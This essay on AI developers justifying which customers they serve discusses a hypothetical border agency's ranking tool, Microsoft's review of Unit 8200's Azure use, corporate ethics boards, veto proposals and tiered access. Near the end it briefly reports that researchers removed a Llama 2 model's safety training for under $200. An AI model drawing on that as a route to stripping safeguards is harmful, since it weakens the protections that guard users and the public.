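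A developer always knows when it builds a custom model or makes an exception to its usage policy. Someone at the company has already decided to treat that customer differently, presumably for a reason, so writing the reason down takes little extra work. A duty triggered by either would cover Claude Gov and the exceptions that Anthropic and OpenAI make for selected agencies.

Resale is harder to handle, because reviewing every hidden end user would mean reviewing thousands of harmless apps. The developer could instead require its partners to report when a customer meets another trigger, and when that customer changes how it uses the model. Partners could do this without sharing any messages, but they may still resist, since a developer that knows who their customers are could try to sell to them directly.

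Credible reports can reveal abuse that the other triggers miss. A report is credible if it contains details that the developer can check, such as dates, documents or the name of a product. Competitors and political opponents make complaints too, so the developer should respond to a report by starting a review rather than cutting the customer off.

### The border agency under review

| Trigger | Translation tool | Ranking upgrade |
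|---|---|---|
| Coercive power | Met | Met |
| Severe or irreversible harm | Possibly, if an officer relies on a mistranslation | Met |
| Custom model or exception | Not met | Met if the usage policy bans detention decisions |
| Resale that hides the end user | Met | Met |
| Credible reports of abuse | Not met | Met once a newspaper reports the ranking |

When the analytics firm first orders the model, the developer asks who will use it and for what. The answer is fairly reassuring, so the developer approves translation on two conditions. Someone who reads the original language must check a translated passage before an officer relies on it to detain a traveller, and the firm must report any new use before it begins.

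A year later, the firm has to report the ranking. The developer now asks about the model's errors, the officers' checks and the traveller's chance of a hearing. It might refuse, or it might offer a tool that points out inconsistencies for an officer to check without giving anyone a score. Either way, it decides before anyone is detained because of the ranking.

If the firm keeps quiet, the developer may learn about the ranking from the newspaper. The developer then holds the same review, but by then the agency has been detaining people for months. The condition about new uses therefore gives travellers the most protection, provided the firm expects to lose the model if it breaks the condition, as Pfizer's distributors risked losing all of Pfizer's medicines.

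### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025, after employees raised concerns about press reports, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. According to Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), an internal team and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

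On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store and process huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the story, including that Israel's defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain services for a unit within the ministry.

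The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but never opened the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The first review had also relied on employees and company documents, and it found nothing. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the Guardian had told the investigators what to look for. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company couldn't get. A developer that cannot read its customers' traffic can therefore still act on a specific report, but somebody has to take the risk of talking to a reporter.

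Under a graded duty, Microsoft would have had to write down years earlier why it was serving a military intelligence unit. The unit had a "customised and segregated area" of Azure, according to Guardian reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026), and had reportedly stored calls there since 2022. Microsoft says nobody told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, what kind of data the unit meant to store, but a duty to justify building the area would have required someone to ask.

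The suspension may not have changed much for Palestinians, since the unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept selling other services to the ministry. Based on their own research, rights groups thought the company should go further. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a letter that several of them sent to the company. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and four other groups asked Microsoft to publish the investigation's findings.

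Microsoft then published a short account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. In it, the company promises stricter review before national-security contracts, new reviews when circumstances change and a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously. These are most of the parts of a graded duty, but the reasons are missing. The summary doesn't explain why Microsoft had thought this customer acceptable or why it was right to keep supplying the rest of the ministry.

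### What the reasons should say, and to whom

IBM staff who propose a use of AI have to answer questions such as whether it could cause harm, who the end user is and whether it violates anyone's rights. These questions are good for finding problems, but a justification also has to explain why the sale is acceptable despite those problems.

For the translation tool, the justification might fit on one page. The developer would name the agency, the analytics firm, the use, and the inspector who can examine the agency's records. It might record that the model gets three dates in every thousand wrong, that a wrong date could get a traveller detained, and that a human translator will therefore check them. It would also give the best objection anyone in the company raised, the answer to it, and what would make the developer stop.

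The page should also compare the sale with other ways of meeting the customer's need, since a better alternative can be a reason to refuse even when the developer doesn't think badly of the customer. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. Reuters reported in 2021 that IBM's ethics board declined because people could make the same checks by hand with less intrusion on privacy.

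A developer should also write down its reasons for serving a customer before it signs the contract, because once the contract is bringing in money, people at the company will easily find reasons for it.

A developer can most easily justify its decisions to its own employees. At IBM (2023), all employees could see the results of the ethics board's reviews, and someone who has worked with a customer may notice what the reviewers missed. But employees may hesitate to object because they depend on the company for their jobs. If the customer is an immigration agency, a refugee charity doesn't have that constraint and may know which languages the agency's officers struggle with. A detained traveller is unlikely to read a developer's website, so publishing a summary would mostly help her through such groups.

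A developer could also appoint outside advisers, but people will argue about whom it picks. Google announced an eight-member ethics council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it the following week. By then one person had declined to join and Google staff had petitioned against another, according to Time's *Google AI ethics council scrapped*.

### Secret customers

When the customer is an intelligence agency, the developer could still write down its reasons when it signs the contract and publish them after, say, five years, unless the agency shows that revealing them would still be dangerous. An executive who knows that people will eventually read her reasons has a motive to write good ones, though publication would come too late to help anyone harmed in the first year.

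A developer could publish aggregate figures much sooner. It might report that in six months it reviewed 40 contracts with agencies that can detain people, refused five and attached conditions to 20. Readers would learn that the developer sometimes refuses contracts, but not whether it refused the right ones.

An outside reviewer with a security clearance could read the contract and the reasons in time to object. She could then say publicly whether the developer had followed its own process and how often she disagreed with the result. But the customer's government grants the clearance and can revoke it, which makes her less independent. Clearances can also divide loyalties inside a company. Microsoft is reviewing how it oversees employees' clearances in some countries outside the United States, and according to The Decoder, its investigators examined whether Israeli employees felt torn between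 the company and the military. A reviewer would be more independent with a fixed term and no prospect of further work from the developer or the agency.

Commercial secrets deserve less protection. If a bank doesn't want rivals to know which model it uses, the developer can leave out the bank's name and still publish the use and the conditions.

### Customers whom the developer turns away

If the developer cuts off the analytics firm, the firm's other clients may lose a tool they rely on. The firm should learn which rule or concern led to the decision and have time to respond, and someone who didn't make the decision should hear its appeal. It should keep its access in the meantime unless that would be dangerous. If a full explanation would teach a fraudster how to avoid detection, the developer can give him the general reason and show the rest to the outside reviewer.

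Microsoft gave Israel's defence ministry something like a hearing when it discussed the suspension with the ministry and invited it to show that its use had complied with the terms of service. A small company has less power to insist on a hearing, so it has more need of a rule that guarantees one.

The number of appeals limits how much justification a developer can offer. Spending ten minutes on each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 74 people working full-time for those six months. A large developer can afford that, but ten minutes is little time to consider an appeal. It would make sense to grade appeals too, with more time for customers whose business depends on the model. Applicants for trusted access mainly need to see the criteria and learn what evidence would change the decision.

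### Do internal reviews change decisions?

Internal panels at the large technology companies have turned down business. In 2020 a financial firm wanted Google's cloud division to help it decide whom to lend to. Google expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, but a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project because a system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination, Reuters reported.

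The committee had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, so it also adopted a policy of declining all deals about creditworthiness until researchers had made more progress on bias. It is sensible for reviewers to write a rule for a whole category after several decisions that depend on the same facts, because sales staff can then stop bringing them the same proposal.

Microsoft's panel reached a compromise on software that can copy a voice from a short sample. The software could give speech back to people who had lost it, but it could also be used to fake recordings of politicians. After more than two years of debate, the panel allowed sales in 2021, on condition that the speaker's consent was verified and trained staff approved each purchase.

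These decisions cost the companies money, so the panels had a practical effect. But the examples came from the companies' own ethics chiefs, who had good reason to choose flattering ones, and the public heard about the decisions only when a reporter asked. Critics told Reuters that such committees can't be truly independent.

Some of these panels have since fared better than others. Microsoft's reviews continue and have covered more than 1,900 cases since 2019. IBM's board also still exists and is now called the Responsible Technology Board. According to IBM, its chairs compare governance to a car's brakes, which "give us the ability to drive faster". That comparison doesn't show whether the board still turns clients away.

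Google has changed the most. Its central Responsible Innovation team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, but the team's founder left that role in January 2024, according to OODA Loop. Google then moved its responsibility teams into other divisions and said in *Building for our AI future* that this would make accountability clearer. *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes Google's reviews of new models and applications before launch. These reviews can make a product safer, but they happen before most customers have ordered it.

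Microsoft said in 2023 that its review process had led it to decline some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. A developer could publish how many proposals it refused, changed or accepted as they were, since the number of reviews alone doesn't show whether they affect decisions. If it accepted all 450 proposals it reviewed as they were, the reviews would look like a formality, although sales staff might also have learned not to propose deals that would be refused.

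### Should reviewers have a veto?

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics reviews without power can make matters worse, because an organisation may treat the discussion as a substitute for changing its decision, which the paper calls "laundering". It proposes a formal power, designed mainly for research institutions, to stop a transfer or deployment that crosses a threshold set in advance, such as a credible risk of surveillance aimed at a marginalised group. A committee would decide, the losing side could appeal, and the rules would protect objectors from retaliation. Communities that bear the harm would have binding votes.

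A committee with that power could have stopped the ranking tool even if the sales department wanted the contract. But someone has to choose who speaks for travellers, and travellers may disagree among themselves. Sahoo and colleagues also accept that hostile groups might capture a committee. A milder version would let reviewers block a sale unless the chief executive overruled them in a signed statement, so that the outside reviewer could read her reasons.

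Competition makes any kind of restraint harder. Sahoo and colleagues describe the problem with a small model in which an organisation chooses a level of restraint *r* between 0 and 1, and its competitors' average restraint is *r̄*. Its payoff is

β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

The first term is the advantage an organisation gains by being less restrained than its competitors. The second is the credit it gets for behaving well, and the third is what it loses through restraint. With the paper's default values (β = 0.8, γ = 0.3 and κ = 0.6), an organisation whose competitors show no restraint does best with *r* = 0.25. If its competitors raise their *r* to 0.3, its own best choice falls to 0.05, because there is now more to gain from the work they refuse. If every organisation reasons this way, they settle at *r* = 0.15.

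A veto solves this in the model only because the model assumes everyone must obey it. If one developer creates a veto and its rivals don't, the customer can move the contract to a rival. Israel's defence units have already shifted much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, The Decoder reports. The American congressman Bill Foster told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits for society's sake reply, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?", and concluded that this is why regulation is necessary.

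A legal duty to give reasons would be easier to impose on all developers than a duty to refuse, because developers could still reach different decisions. The reasons for one refusal would also help the next reviewer. If a developer turns down the ranking tool and a reviewer shared by the industry tells its rivals why, a rival can still take the contract, but it can't later say that it didn't know about those reasons. Foreign developers might remain outside the law, so some customers would still find a supplier that doesn't ask them to explain their plans.

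### Would tiers of access be simpler?

Regulators could instead sort models into tiers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three. Almost anyone could use the tier for learning, users would have to register for the research and development tier, and only vetted organisations could use the tier for frontier models. Public bodies would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these measures gave different tiers, the highest would apply.

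This would change decisions, because an organisation that failed vetting would get no access. It would also reduce the pressure from competitors, since a developer couldn't win customers by asking fewer questions. But the tiers are based mostly on how dangerous a system is, which is a poor guide to what a particular customer will do with it. The border agency's translation and ranking tools run on the same frontier model, and the model's capability alone would put both in the top tier. If the furniture shop's refund tool used that model, it would be in the top tier too, and the shop would need vetting. A ranking tool built on a weaker model might land in a lower tier, although its use could lead to just as many people being detained.

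Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate the strongest models in fewer hands. Tiers would be most useful for deciding which models need trusted access, but the developer or regulator would still need reasons for admitting one applicant and rejecting another.

### Models that anyone can download

None of the triggers works for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because it has no orders to review or customers to question, and it can't withdraw the model from an agency that abuses it. Safeguards inside the model help only a little. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing.

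Such a developer can still justify the release itself. It would have to do so beforehand, with reasons that cover the worst users it can foresee as well as the best. It could assess how much the model adds to what people can already do with downloadable models, and weigh that against benefits such as letting a hospital keep patients' records on its own computers or letting outsiders inspect the model. If the harm would be severe and the model adds a lot, the developer could first offer access through its own servers, since it can withdraw that access later.

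Firms further along the chain do choose customers. If the analytics firm downloads an open model and builds the ranking tool on it, that firm, rather than the model's maker, can give reasons specific to the case, because it knows the agency and the use. The model's maker takes on the same duty if it sends engineers to help. But if the border agency downloads the model and builds the tool with its own staff, there is no supplier to ask, and only the agency can explain to the traveller why it ranked her.
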